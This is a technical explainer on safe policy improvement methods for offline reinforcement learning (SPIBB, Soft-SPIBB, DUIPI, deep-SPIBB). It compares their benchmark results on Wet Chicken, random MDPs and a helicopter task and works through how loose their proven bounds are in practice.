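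With plenty of data, the budget or the cutoff hurts performance because it still forces the policy to take some inferior actions that the baseline takes, while RaMDP can drop them all. With its penalties, RaMDP also had better average performance than plain optimisation on both benchmarks, so ignoring uncertainty is a mistake even for someone who doesn't care about the worst case.

DUIPI does not fit this pattern. On the random problems, with 100 or more trajectories, its worst runs were better than those of every other method, including the ones that restrict the policy. On the river, its average was among the lowest, and Scholl and colleagues suspect that it estimates the variance badly there. The 1-step version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB is also an exception, since it restricts the policy but still did badly in the worst runs. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB nearly closes the gap in mean performance,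 which makes it the best compromise in these tests for small datasets.

### Settings tuned on the true environment

All the rankings from 2019 on compare methods at their best settings, which the experimenters found by measuring true performance. Scholl plotted the full distribution of results for each candidate setting, checked how often the policy fell below the baseline, and chose the setting that gave the most improvement without too many such failures. He defends this as the fairest comparison because it depends least on his own judgement.

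A real user has one dataset and cannot measure a policy's true performance before deploying it. Choosing the budget with the best estimated performance would not work either. A larger budget permits every policy that a smaller one does, so the exact solver's value in M̂ never falls as ε grows, and this rule would always choose the largest budget available. The tuned results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the methods' performance than to what a user should expect.

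How much this matters depends on how well a setting carries over from one problem to the next. On the random problems, settings were tuned to the whole family of problems, while on Wet Chicken they were tuned to the same river used in the tests. Between the two benchmarks, the best budget for the full Soft-SPIBB algorithms changed by a factor of two, SPIBB's best cutoff went from 10 to 7, and R-MIN's stayed at 3. RaMDP's best weight changed by a factor of 40. That weight is in units of reward, and Wet Chicken gives a reward of up to 4 every turn, while the random problems give a reward of 1 once. Using the random problems' weight of 0.05 on Wet Chicken would be close to plain optimisation, which had the worst failures of all. The budget has no units, which may be a stronger practical argument for Soft-SPIBB than its lead in any single ranking.

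The tuned parameter values also guarantee little safety on their own. With ξ = 0.1, DUIPI's lowered value would be a valid lower bound only about 54% of the time, even if all its assumptions were true.

### Later tests on finite problems

Several later papers on finite problems build on SPIBB's hard cutoff rather than the soft budget, including *More for Less* (2023) and work by Engelen and colleagues and by Galesloot and colleagues. *More for Less* derives smaller cutoffs for the same guaranteed loss. It reran Π_b-SPIBB on a 25-state gridworld, on Wet Chicken and on a resource-gathering task with 376 states. With the smallest cutoff, the policy began to improve on the gridworld baseline with about half the data that standard SPIBB needed.

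*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) tested SPIBB on small problems where the agent cannot see the full state and must rely on a limited memory of its observations. On Tiger and Voicemail, SPIBB beat plain optimisation at every dataset size, probably because it kept some of the baseline's randomness while data were scarce. But when the agent had too little memory for the task, both methods settled on fixed choices that were worse than the baseline. More data did not help, because it let SPIBB depart from the baseline, and raising the cutoff was not enough either. Only more memory made the improvement reliable. Soft-SPIBB would probably have the same weakness, because its error estimates also shrink as the counts grow, even when the model is too simple for the problem.

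## How much the proven bound says in practice

The corrected theorem bounds the loss relative to the baseline by εG_max/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is useless at the settings that performed best in the experiments. On the Random MDPs benchmark, where γ = 0.95, those settings were ε = 2 and δ = 1. The bound is then 2 · G_max/0.05 = 40·G_max, and it is guaranteed to hold only with probability at least zero.

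Returns on this benchmark lie between 0 and 1, so G_max is 1, or 1/2 if the returns are centred on zero. The theorem therefore allows a loss of 40 or 20, but as Scholl points out, the values of two policies can never differ by more than 1. A smaller δ would not be enough to fix this. The budget would have to be below 0.1, a twentieth of the tuned value, for the theorem to rule out even the largest possible loss. On Wet Chicken, the tuned budget of 1 allows a loss of 800 points, although the optimal policy is worth only 43.1.

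### Wet Chicken with a small budget

Scholl and colleagues therefore repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with settings that make the bound meaningful. The reward is at most 4 per turn, so returns lie between 0 and 4/(1 − 0.95) = 80, and G_max is 40 after centring. With ε = 0.01, the allowed loss is 0.01 · 40/0.05 = 8 points. They set δ to 0.01, so the bound should hold in at least 99% of runs.

The baseline in this test picks a random action on one turn in five instead of one in ten, which doubles the data on the actions it otherwise avoids. The baseline has a value of 29.5, so the guaranteed floor for the new policy is 21.5. Even with the extra data, this floor is only 0.8 above the value of a policy that picks every action at random, which is 20.7.

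The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs and the floor for two versions of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, one with Hoeffding's error function and one with the variance-based error function. The last two columns are for DUIPI, which derives its floor from an estimated variance.

| Turns recorded | Hoeffding, worst 1% | Variance-based, worst 1% | Floor for both | DUIPI, worst 1% | DUIPI, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
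| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The floor for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is the same in every row because it depends only on numbers fixed in advance. The user therefore knows the guarantee before seeing any data, but more data does not improve it and only lets the policy move further from the baseline within the same budget. To get a higher floor from more data, the user would have to lower ε.

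With 10,000 turns, the algorithm gains almost nothing. On small datasets, DUIPI returns the baseline without its random actions, and that policy also scores 29.7. After a million turns, the Hoeffding version has gained 2.6 of the 13.6 points between the baseline and the optimal policy, and the variance-based version has gained 5.9.

The floor held in every run, although the theorem allows it to fail in 1% of them. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound may be too loose. This is plausible because the proof assumes that every estimate is wrong by the full amount allowed, in the harmful direction, in every state the boat passes through.

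Scholl had hoped that the slightly stronger form of the theorem would help. It adds the new policy's gain on the Monte Carlo values in the starting state, but the largest such gain in this experiment was about 0.27, which only reduces the allowed loss from 8 to 7.73. He also found that the 1-step version gave essentially the same results as the full algorithm, probably because one round is enough to find the best policy within such a small budget.

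The results after a million turns show how performance depends on the two safety parameters:

| Setting | Floor | Hoeffding, worst 1% | Variance-based, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.005, δ = 0.01 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 | 21.5 | 31.9 | 34.9 |

Halving ε halves every change the policy may make and nearly halves the gain of the Hoeffding version, from 2.6 to 1.4 points. Reducing δ to a tenth raises e_Q by only 11%, because δ is inside a logarithm and a square root. A user who wants more certainty therefore gives up much less of the gain than one who wants a smaller allowed loss.

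### How many visits a change requires

Moving probability m between two actions with N samples each uses 2m · e_Q of the budget. Setting this equal to ε and solving for N gives

N = 8m² · log(2|S||A|/δ) / ε²

Wet Chicken has 25 states and 5 actions, so the logarithm is 10.1 at δ = 0.01. With ε = 0.01, switching completely from one action to another requires about 810,000 visits to each. Shifting a tenth of the probability requires about 8,100 visits to each, because the required number grows with the square of the probability shifted.

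Real counts are uneven, which makes changes harder. In each state, this baseline takes its preferred action 84% of the time and each of the other four 4%. If one state accounts for a tenth of a million-turn record, it has 100,000 visits, and only 4,000 of them take any given rare action. The budget then allows at most 0.12 of probability to move from the preferred action to that rare one, and the greedy procedure would stop at 0.07 in a single transfer. With a 5,000-turn record, the budget's limit is 0.008. Moving all of the preferred action's probability to the rare one would take 5.3 million visits to that state.

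The formula can also be written in terms of the allowed loss ζ, by substituting ε = ζ(1 − γ)/G_max:

N = 8m² · G_max² · log(2|S||A|/δ) / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²)

Limiting the loss to 1 point instead of 8 multiplies the required data by 64, to about 52 million visits per action for a complete switch. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) matters even more. When rewards arrive every turn, G_max is proportional to the horizon, so the required number of visits grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 turns therefore requires 16 times as many visits for the same guarantee in points.

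The bound is no easier to satisfy on the Random MDPs benchmark. To limit the loss to 0.1 with δ = 0.05, where returns lie between 0 and 1, the user again needs ε = 0.01. Moving all the probability from one action to another then requires about 719,000 independent returns for each action. The largest datasets in the 2019 experiments had 2,000 trajectories, which provide at most 2,000 such returns per state-action pair if each trajectory contributes one. With 2,000 returns per pair, the policy could shift about 5% of the probability between two actions.

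The variance-based error function reduces these numbers when returns vary little. For actions on the river whose returns have a standard deviation of 4 points, a complete switch at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01 takes about 25,000 returns per action instead of 810,000. Shifting a tenth of the probability takes about 1,350 instead of 8,100. The advantage grows with the amount of data. This fits the table, where the two versions perform about the same up to 10,000 turns and differ after that.

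### One long trajectory

The theorem requires independent returns, but each Wet Chicken dataset is a single trajectory, so its returns overlap and are not independent. Scholl and colleagues do not mention spacing the returns out for this test, so the theorem does not strictly cover their results, even though the floor held.

The visit counts above are therefore too optimistic for a record of this kind. With the earlier spacing of 90 turns, a million turns provide at most 11,112 returns per pair. Even if two actions both reached this maximum, the policy could shift only 0.12 of their probability from one to the other at ε = 0.01 under Hoeffding's error function. Switching completely from one action to the other would take at least 73 million turns.

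Scholl tested this spacing with the variance-based version. The policies stayed closer to the baseline, but they still performed better than those from the Hoeffding version without spacing. The choice of error function therefore mattered more on this river than the loss of overlapping returns.

### The higher floor of DUIPI

If action values are normally distributed, subtracting 2.33 estimated standard deviations gives DUIPI a 99% lower bound. The user learns this bound only after training, because it depends on the variance under the finished policy. In this test, the bound rises with more data, unlike that of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. It equals the baseline's value of 29.5 with 100,000 turns and is 7.7 points higher with 500,000, which would guarantee a real improvement.

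Up to 50,000 turns, DUIPI only reproduces the baseline without its random actions, so the floor rises in those rows because the estimates become more certain. Between 100,000 and 500,000 turns, its worst runs improve from 30.1 to 37.7. If the user asks for 99.9% instead of 99%, the result falls to 35.4 at 500,000 turns but is unchanged at a million.

The floor depends on three simplifications in DUIPI, which treats the effect of estimation errors as linear, ignores correlations between state-action pairs, and assumes that action values are normally distributed even though they are bounded. The floor's probability applies to one action value at a time, whereas the theorem for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB covers all states at once.

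Scholl checked the 99% floor run by run and found no violations. He also noted that the results looked roughly normally distributed. This supports using DUIPI's floor on this river when the record is long, but it does not show that the simplifications are harmless elsewhere.

Scholl suggests trying a similar distributional assumption for Soft-SPIBB. Under the variance-based bound, the complete switch takes 25,000 independent returns per action. If average returns were normally distributed and individual returns had a known standard deviation of 4 points, roughly 6,200 would be enough, but the guarantee would no longer be proven for every possible decision process.

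### The cutoff for SPIBB

Π_b-SPIBB also has a valid proof, so Scholl and colleagues worked out which cutoff would give it the same allowed loss of 8 points. Ignoring the estimated gain, which is known only after training, the bound of Laroche and colleagues requires

N_∧ = 32 · V_max² · log(2|S||A|·2^|S|/δ) / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²)

V_max is set to 20, about half the range of the policies' values on the river. The reported cutoff for δ = 0.05 is 1,832,114. The test leaves out Π_b-SPIBB because that algorithm would return the baseline unchanged unless the record had far more than 10 million turns.

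The printed cutoff of 1,832,114 is slightly too low. With V_max squared, the formula gives about 2,067,700 for δ = 0.05 and the printed figure for δ = 0.95, so the calculation probably used 1 − δ in place of δ. The printed formula also omits the square on V_max, which would reduce the cutoff to about 103,000. These mistakes do not affect the decision to leave the algorithm out, because the baseline takes each rare action on only 4% of its turns in a state and would need about 52 million turns in that state alone to reach the correct cutoff for one of them.

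For a complete switch, the soft method's requirement has the same form as SPIBB's, with 8·G_max² in place of 32·V_max². These factors are equal with G_max = 40 and V_max = 20, so the requirements differ only in the logarithm, which at δ = 0.05 is 25.8 for SPIBB and 8.5 for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. The soft method's requirement is therefore about 681,000 independent returns per action, a third of the SPIBB cutoff.

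The larger practical difference is that the soft budget allows partial changes. It lets an action's probability shift by a tenth after about 6,800 returns, while Π_b-SPIBB can't change the probability at all below its cutoff. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB could therefore improve on the baseline with records far too short for Π_b-SPIBB.

### Tighter bounds since 2022

Later work has considerably tightened the guarantees for hard cutoffs. *More for Less*, a 2023 paper by Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, removes the factor 2^|S| (the number of possible sets of next states) from the SPIBB bound.

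*More for Less* replaces each transition that has more than two possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no steps. If an action can lead to four states, the first step decides between the first state and the rest, the next between the second state and the remaining two, and so on. The error of each step is easier to bound because there are only two outcomes. The chain adds artificial states, so the bound must cover more pairs, but the number of pairs is inside the logarithm, which becomes log(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The required cutoff therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of linearly. The chain is used only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change.

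A second version uses the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a yes-or-no probability after a given number of observations. It gives a still smaller cutoff, which the user finds by numerical search. The table applies these bounds to the river, with δ = 0.05 and an allowed loss of 8 points:

| Bound | Samples per action for a complete switch |
|---|---|
| Π_b-SPIBB, original bound | 2,067,700 |
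| Π_b-SPIBB, two-outcome steps | 1,179,000 |
| Π_b-SPIBB, beta distribution | 868,000 |
| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | 681,000 (independent returns) |

The newer bounds almost close the gap between SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB for complete switches. On a long trajectory, they may even reverse it in SPIBB's favor, because SPIBB counts every recorded transition while the soft method needs returns that are far apart in the trajectory.

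The method in *More for Less* doesn't tighten the bound for the soft constraint, because the corrected theorem uses e_Q, which does not contain the factor 2^|S|. The method could make e_P smaller, but the Soft-SPIBB theorem that uses e_P also needs Assumption 1, which fails in ordinary problems. The paper mentions Soft-SPIBB only as related work.

The paper calls even the improved cutoffs infeasible in practice. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and an allowed loss of 0.1, the formulas give about 100 million samples per state-action pair for the original bound, 21 million for two-outcome steps and 16 million for the beta distribution.

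Engelen and colleagues reduce the data requirement by using knowledge about the problem. If the user knows that several state-action pairs have the same transition probabilities, as when a robot slips equally often everywhere, their method pools the samples from those pairs. It also removes actions that an optimal policy would never take, whatever the transition probabilities. Each technique made SPIBB up to about a hundred times more data-efficient on some benchmarks. Pooling made the worst runs worse on several of these benchmarks, because one wrong estimate then affects many pairs.

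The guarantees in those experiments were still loose. With a cutoff of 200 and δ = 0.05, the allowed loss was about 2,895 on the Taxi benchmark and 41 in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. Raising the cutoff to 1,000 reduced the rock-paper-scissors figure to 19. Pooling cannot be applied directly to Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, because two pairs with the same transition probabilities can still have different returns. Removing actions that are certain to be inferior does not depend on the data or the cutoff, so it could also be done before running a soft method. Engelen and colleagues tested it only with SPIBB.

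In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still describe the data needed for a tight guarantee of improvement as "prohibitively large". They add a different kind of guarantee to SPIBB with a shield that blocks actions when the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state is too low. The shield computes this probability from the data and a list of unsafe states. The user has to know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The shield addresses specific accidents that a limit on average return does not, but it does not change the soft constraint's own bound.

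The method most similar to the corrected soft method is in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm changes the policy only in states where some action has enough samples and an estimated value at least as high as the baseline's average. Everywhere else it follows the baseline, without needing the baseline's action probabilities. It combines a hard cutoff on sample count with a condition much like the advantage condition in Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, but applies that condition to each action separately instead of to the policy's average.

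Sharma and colleagues prove bounds that do not grow with the number of states and actions. The same improvement would help the soft constraint only modestly, because these numbers appear only inside the logarithm in e_Q. On Wet Chicken with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, removing them would reduce the returns needed per action for a complete switch from 810,000 to about 424,000.

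## Versions with neural networks

All the methods so far need a count for each state-action pair. These counts are useless when states are described by continuous quantities such as position and speed, because the data almost never contain the same state twice. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore also proposed a version of Soft-SPIBB that replaces the table of action values with a neural network, and the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain.

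### Fitting action values without a model

This form never builds the estimated model M̂. In round k, the program computes a target for each recorded transition from state s_j to state s′_j, with action a_j and reward r_j:

y_j = r_j + γ Σ_a′ π_{k+1}(a′|s′_j) · Q_k(s′_j, a′)

The probabilities π_{k+1} come from the same improvement step as before, exact or greedy, applied to Q_k in state s′_j. The program then fits the next action values, Q_{k+1}(s_j, a_j), to the targets by regression.

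Nadjahi and colleagues proved that this procedure matches the model-based one when the counts are exact. In a table, the best least-squares fit for a state-action pair is the average of its targets. Suppose the boatman paddled four times at the edge, staying there three times and going over once. The average target is 0.75 + 0.9 · (0.75 · V(edge) + 0.25 · V(upstream)), where V is the average of Q_k under the new policy. M̂ gives the same expression, because its probabilities are the observed fractions.

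This equality no longer holds with a neural network, because fitting the value of one state also changes the values of others. The loss function also affects the learned values. According to Scholl, the 2019 program used the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, to limit the influence of outliers. If three targets are 10 and one is 0, their average is 7.5, but a prediction of 9.67 minimizes the Huber loss with a threshold of 1. The Huber loss can therefore give rare disasters less weight than their frequency warrants, which is undesirable in a method meant to be safe.

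The network is a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes a state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. Nadjahi and colleagues called the combination Approx-Soft-SPIBB-DQN. They left out the exact version because it would have to solve a linear program for every next state in every training step.

### Counting by distance

In place of N(s,a), the 2019 experiments used a pseudo-count:

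Ñ(s,a) = Σ_{j: a_j = a} max(0, 1 − 5 · d(s, s_j))

Here d is the Euclidean distance between two states. A recorded use of the same action counts as 1 in an identical state, as 0.5 at a distance of 0.1, and as nothing at 0.2 or beyond. The error function is then

e(s,a) = 1 / √Ñ(s,a)

Three uses of an action at distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 give a pseudo-count of 1.25 and an error of 0.89. An action with no recorded use nearby has an infinite error, so it keeps its baseline probability.

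The error no longer includes the logarithm in e_P and e_Q, because that logarithm contains the number of states, which is now infinite. Removing it also removes the risk level δ, so the error no longer gives a bound that holds with a stated probability. In the 50-state problem with δ = 1, e_Q is 3.46/√N, so a budget of 0.6 in the new units is about as strict as a budget of 2.1 in that problem, close to the tuned value of 2.

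No safety theorem covers the neural-network versions, as Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. The corrected theorem from 2021 does not help, because it requires several independent returns for each state-action pair. Averaging over neighbouring states would give more returns per pair, but returns from different states have different expected values, and a proof would have to bound that difference.

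The pseudo-count also has practical drawbacks. The program must compute it for every state the new policy reaches, so it has to keep the whole dataset after training. For 10,000 transitions, computing the pseudo-counts took about 20 minutes, almost as long as training the network. The pseudo-count also only makes sense where nearby states behave alike, so the authors chose such a task.

### The helicopter task

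A helicopter starts at a random position in one corner of a box, with a random velocity. It can thrust forwards, backwards or not at all in each of two dimensions, which makes nine actions, and noise disturbs its motion. If it flies too fast, the episode ends with a reward of −1. The episode also ends when it leaves the box, with a reward that rises to 10 near the opposite corner. The baseline is a DQN trained by trial and error, then softened so that it sometimes takes actions other than the one with the highest estimated value.

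Laroche and Tachet des Combes had tested *SPIBB-DQN*, which applies the hard cutoff to the same kind of pseudo-count, on this task. They found that plain DQN could produce very different policies from the same dataset, depending only on the random seed. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore generated 20 datasets of each size and trained 15 policies on each dataset, for 300 runs per setting.

The results below use the best setting for each method. Each cell gives the mean and then the 10%-CVaR (the average over the worst 30 runs). The baseline scored 2.30 and 1.59.

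| Method | 1,000 transitions | 3,000 transitions | 6,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.91 / −1.00 | −0.72 / −1.00 | 0.07 / −1.00 | 0.22 / −1.00 |
| RaMDP-DQN | not reported | 0.85 / −0.70 | not reported | 3.21 / 1.65 |
| SPIBB-DQN | 2.74 / 1.91 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 3.30 / 2.41 | 3.39 / 2.46 |
| Soft-SPIBB-DQN | 2.72 / 1.88 | 3.23 / 2.38 | 3.39 / 2.54 | 3.61 / 2.69 |

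Plain DQN was far worse than the baseline at every dataset size, and its worst runs all ended with the helicopter flying too fast. Both SPIBB methods improved on the baseline even with 1,000 transitions. The soft version had no lead at that size and almost none at 3,000, but at 10,000 it led by 0.22 on average and 0.23 in the worst runs. By contrast, in the 2018 gridworld the soft methods were ahead on small datasets, and the hard cutoff overtook most of them on larger ones.

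The worst-run figures include considerable measurement noise. The baseline is a single fixed policy, yet its 10%-CVaR is 0.71 below its mean because each score comes from a limited number of test flights. The 300 runs also use only 20 datasets, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

RaMDP, which penalises rarely sampled actions, nearly caught up on average at 10,000 transitions. Laroche and Tachet des Combes had found that it performed far below the baseline with the same amount of data, although they tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 1,000. RaMDP's performance seems to depend heavily on implementation details.

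Nadjahi and colleagues also found that the soft version was less sensitive to its hyperparameter setting than SPIBB-DQN and more stable across dataset sizes. It took about 50% longer to run.

### A river with continuous positions

Scholl repeated the comparison on a version of Wet Chicken in which the boat's position along the river is continuous but it still keeps to one of five lanes. He used a smaller network and added the one-sided heuristic, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. The baseline, again a softened DQN, scored 2.411. The table gives means over 100 runs, with standard errors in brackets.

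| Method | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.068 (0.065) | 1.119 (0.062) |
| RaMDP-DQN | 1.903 (0.054) | 1.767 (0.065) |
| SPIBB-DQN | 2.474 (0.003) | 2.483 (0.003) |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB-DQN | 2.450 (0.004) | 2.464 (0.005) |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB-DQN | 2.450 (0.003) | 2.473 (0.003) |

Only the three SPIBB methods beat the baseline, and by no more than 3%. Their scores also varied much less between runs. Scholl judged reliability by this spread because the worst 1% of 100 runs is a single run.

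The hard cutoff did better than the soft budget here, contrary to the helicopter results. The gap is small but several standard errors wide, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Insufficient tuning is a more likely explanation, since Scholl did not have the computing time for a thorough search. His best budgets were 2 for the two-sided rule and 0.2 for the one-sided rule, a tenfold difference, compared with a twofold difference on the finite problems. If the error is again 1/√Ñ, a budget of 2 permits a complete switch between two actions with a pseudo-count of 1 each, so it barely restricts the policy. The one-sided rule did no better than the two-sided rule at 3,000 transitions, and its lead at 10,000 is within the noise.

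### A baseline estimated from the data

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* also tested Soft-SPIBB in practice when the program has to estimate the baseline's action probabilities.

Over 250,000 runs on the randomly generated finite problems, Soft-SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. According to the paper, this is because the estimate is better than the true baseline in some states and worse in others, and the optimiser can steer towards the states where it is better. On small datasets, however, the bad runs with the estimated baseline were about as bad as those of the estimated baseline itself, which were well below the true baseline.

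The helicopter task requires a different estimate of the baseline policy, and the paper tests two. One is a neural network trained to predict the recorded action. The other sets each action's probability to its share of the pseudo-counts around a state. Neither reproduces the baseline well. With 10,000 transitions, the network's policy scored 1.88 and the count-based policy scored 1.26, compared with 2.27 for the true baseline.

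The methods started from these copies and gave the following results over 1,000 datasets. "Improved" is the share of runs that beat the true baseline's average.

| Method | Baseline used | Mean, 3,000 | Improved, 3,000 | Mean, 10,000 | Improved, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | true | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | network | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| SPIBB | counts | 2.23 | 51.4% | 2.75 | 93.0% |
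| Soft-SPIBB | true | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | network | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | counts | 2.66 | 78.5% | 3.45 | 98.0% |
| RaMDP | none | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |

Soft-SPIBB loses less than SPIBB when the baseline estimate is bad. With 10,000 transitions, the count-based copy is one point worse than the true baseline, but the policy Soft-SPIBB trains from it is only 0.09 worse. This is probably because SPIBB's hard cutoff makes the policy reproduce the copy's mistakes wherever data are scarce, while Soft-SPIBB's budget lets it correct some of them. These runs also support the earlier finding that Soft-SPIBB does better than SPIBB when the true baseline is known, and here its lead is already clear at 3,000 transitions. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on the 2019 paper, so this is not an independent replication.

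With 3,000 transitions and an estimated baseline, more than a fifth of Soft-SPIBB policies were worse than the policy they were meant to improve.

The paper's theorem for estimated baselines covers only finite problems, and the extra term it adds to the allowed loss is large:

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 · log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of trajectories, and the probability of failure rises by 2δ′. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.05 and 2,000 trajectories, the term is 15.6 on a problem where no return exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories. Laroche and colleagues nevertheless say on their project page that both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB keep their guarantees when the baseline is learnt, although the original Soft-SPIBB has no valid guarantee.

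### Deep-SPIBB

The most direct successor is deep-SPIBB, which Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) introduced in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its constraint is the soft one:

Σ_a û(s,a) · |π(a|s) − β̂(a|s)| ≤ ε

β̂ is a neural estimate of the baseline, û is an estimate of uncertainty, and the program uses the greedy approximation from 2019. Distances between states mean little when the state is an image, so the uncertainty comes from a group of networks instead. Each one learns, on the recorded states, to imitate a fixed network with random weights. Where the imitation is poor, the state is probably unlike those in the data. This gives an uncertainty û(s) for the state, and the error for an action is

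û(s,a) = û(s) / √β̂(a|s)

With exact counts, û(s) would be c/√N(s) and β̂(a|s) would be N(s,a)/N(s), so the formula would reduce to the familiar c/√N(s,a).

Deep-SPIBB can also use different budgets for training and for the final policy. With a training budget of zero, the network learns the baseline's action values, and one improvement step based on those values produces the final policy, much as in the 1-step versions. On two Atari games, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a training budget well below the final one often worked best. They suggest that when the uncertainty estimates are poor, a larger training budget lets wrong values spread from state to state. With exact counts, by contrast, stopping after one step had been a disadvantage on larger datasets.

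The method was tested on two simple tasks, balancing a pole and catching a falling object, with five kinds of dataset for each. On all ten datasets, the version with two budgets beat a penalty method that used the same uncertainty estimates, and it was the best method overall on nine. On Atari games with 1% of the usual data, it scored two to four times as much as imitating the baseline and roughly the same as conservative Q-learning, a popular method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions without estimating uncertainty. The penalty method never matched plain imitation on Atari. A stronger penalty only makes it seek out states where the faulty uncertainty estimate is low, while a smaller budget always moves the policy back toward the baseline.

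One of their checks, on the game Seaquest, raises doubts about how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. Replacing û(s) with a constant still gave better results than using an estimator trained on states and actions together. The authors conclude that the state-dependent part either matters little in this game or is estimated too poorly to help. With a constant û(s), an action that the baseline takes 1% of the time has an error of 10 whether the data contain it once or ten thousand times. The budget therefore doesn't loosen as data accumulate, although that was the original reason for weighting it by error.

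These experiments also provide little evidence about safety, because they report averages over ten datasets of each kind, or three on Atari, with no measure of the worst runs. The method works only with a finite set of actions, and the paper describes choosing the two budgets without access to the environment as an open problem.

Some applied work still uses the hard cutoff. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), on life support for children with heart or lung failure, combines the cutoff with an estimated baseline and fits the action values with boosted decision trees.
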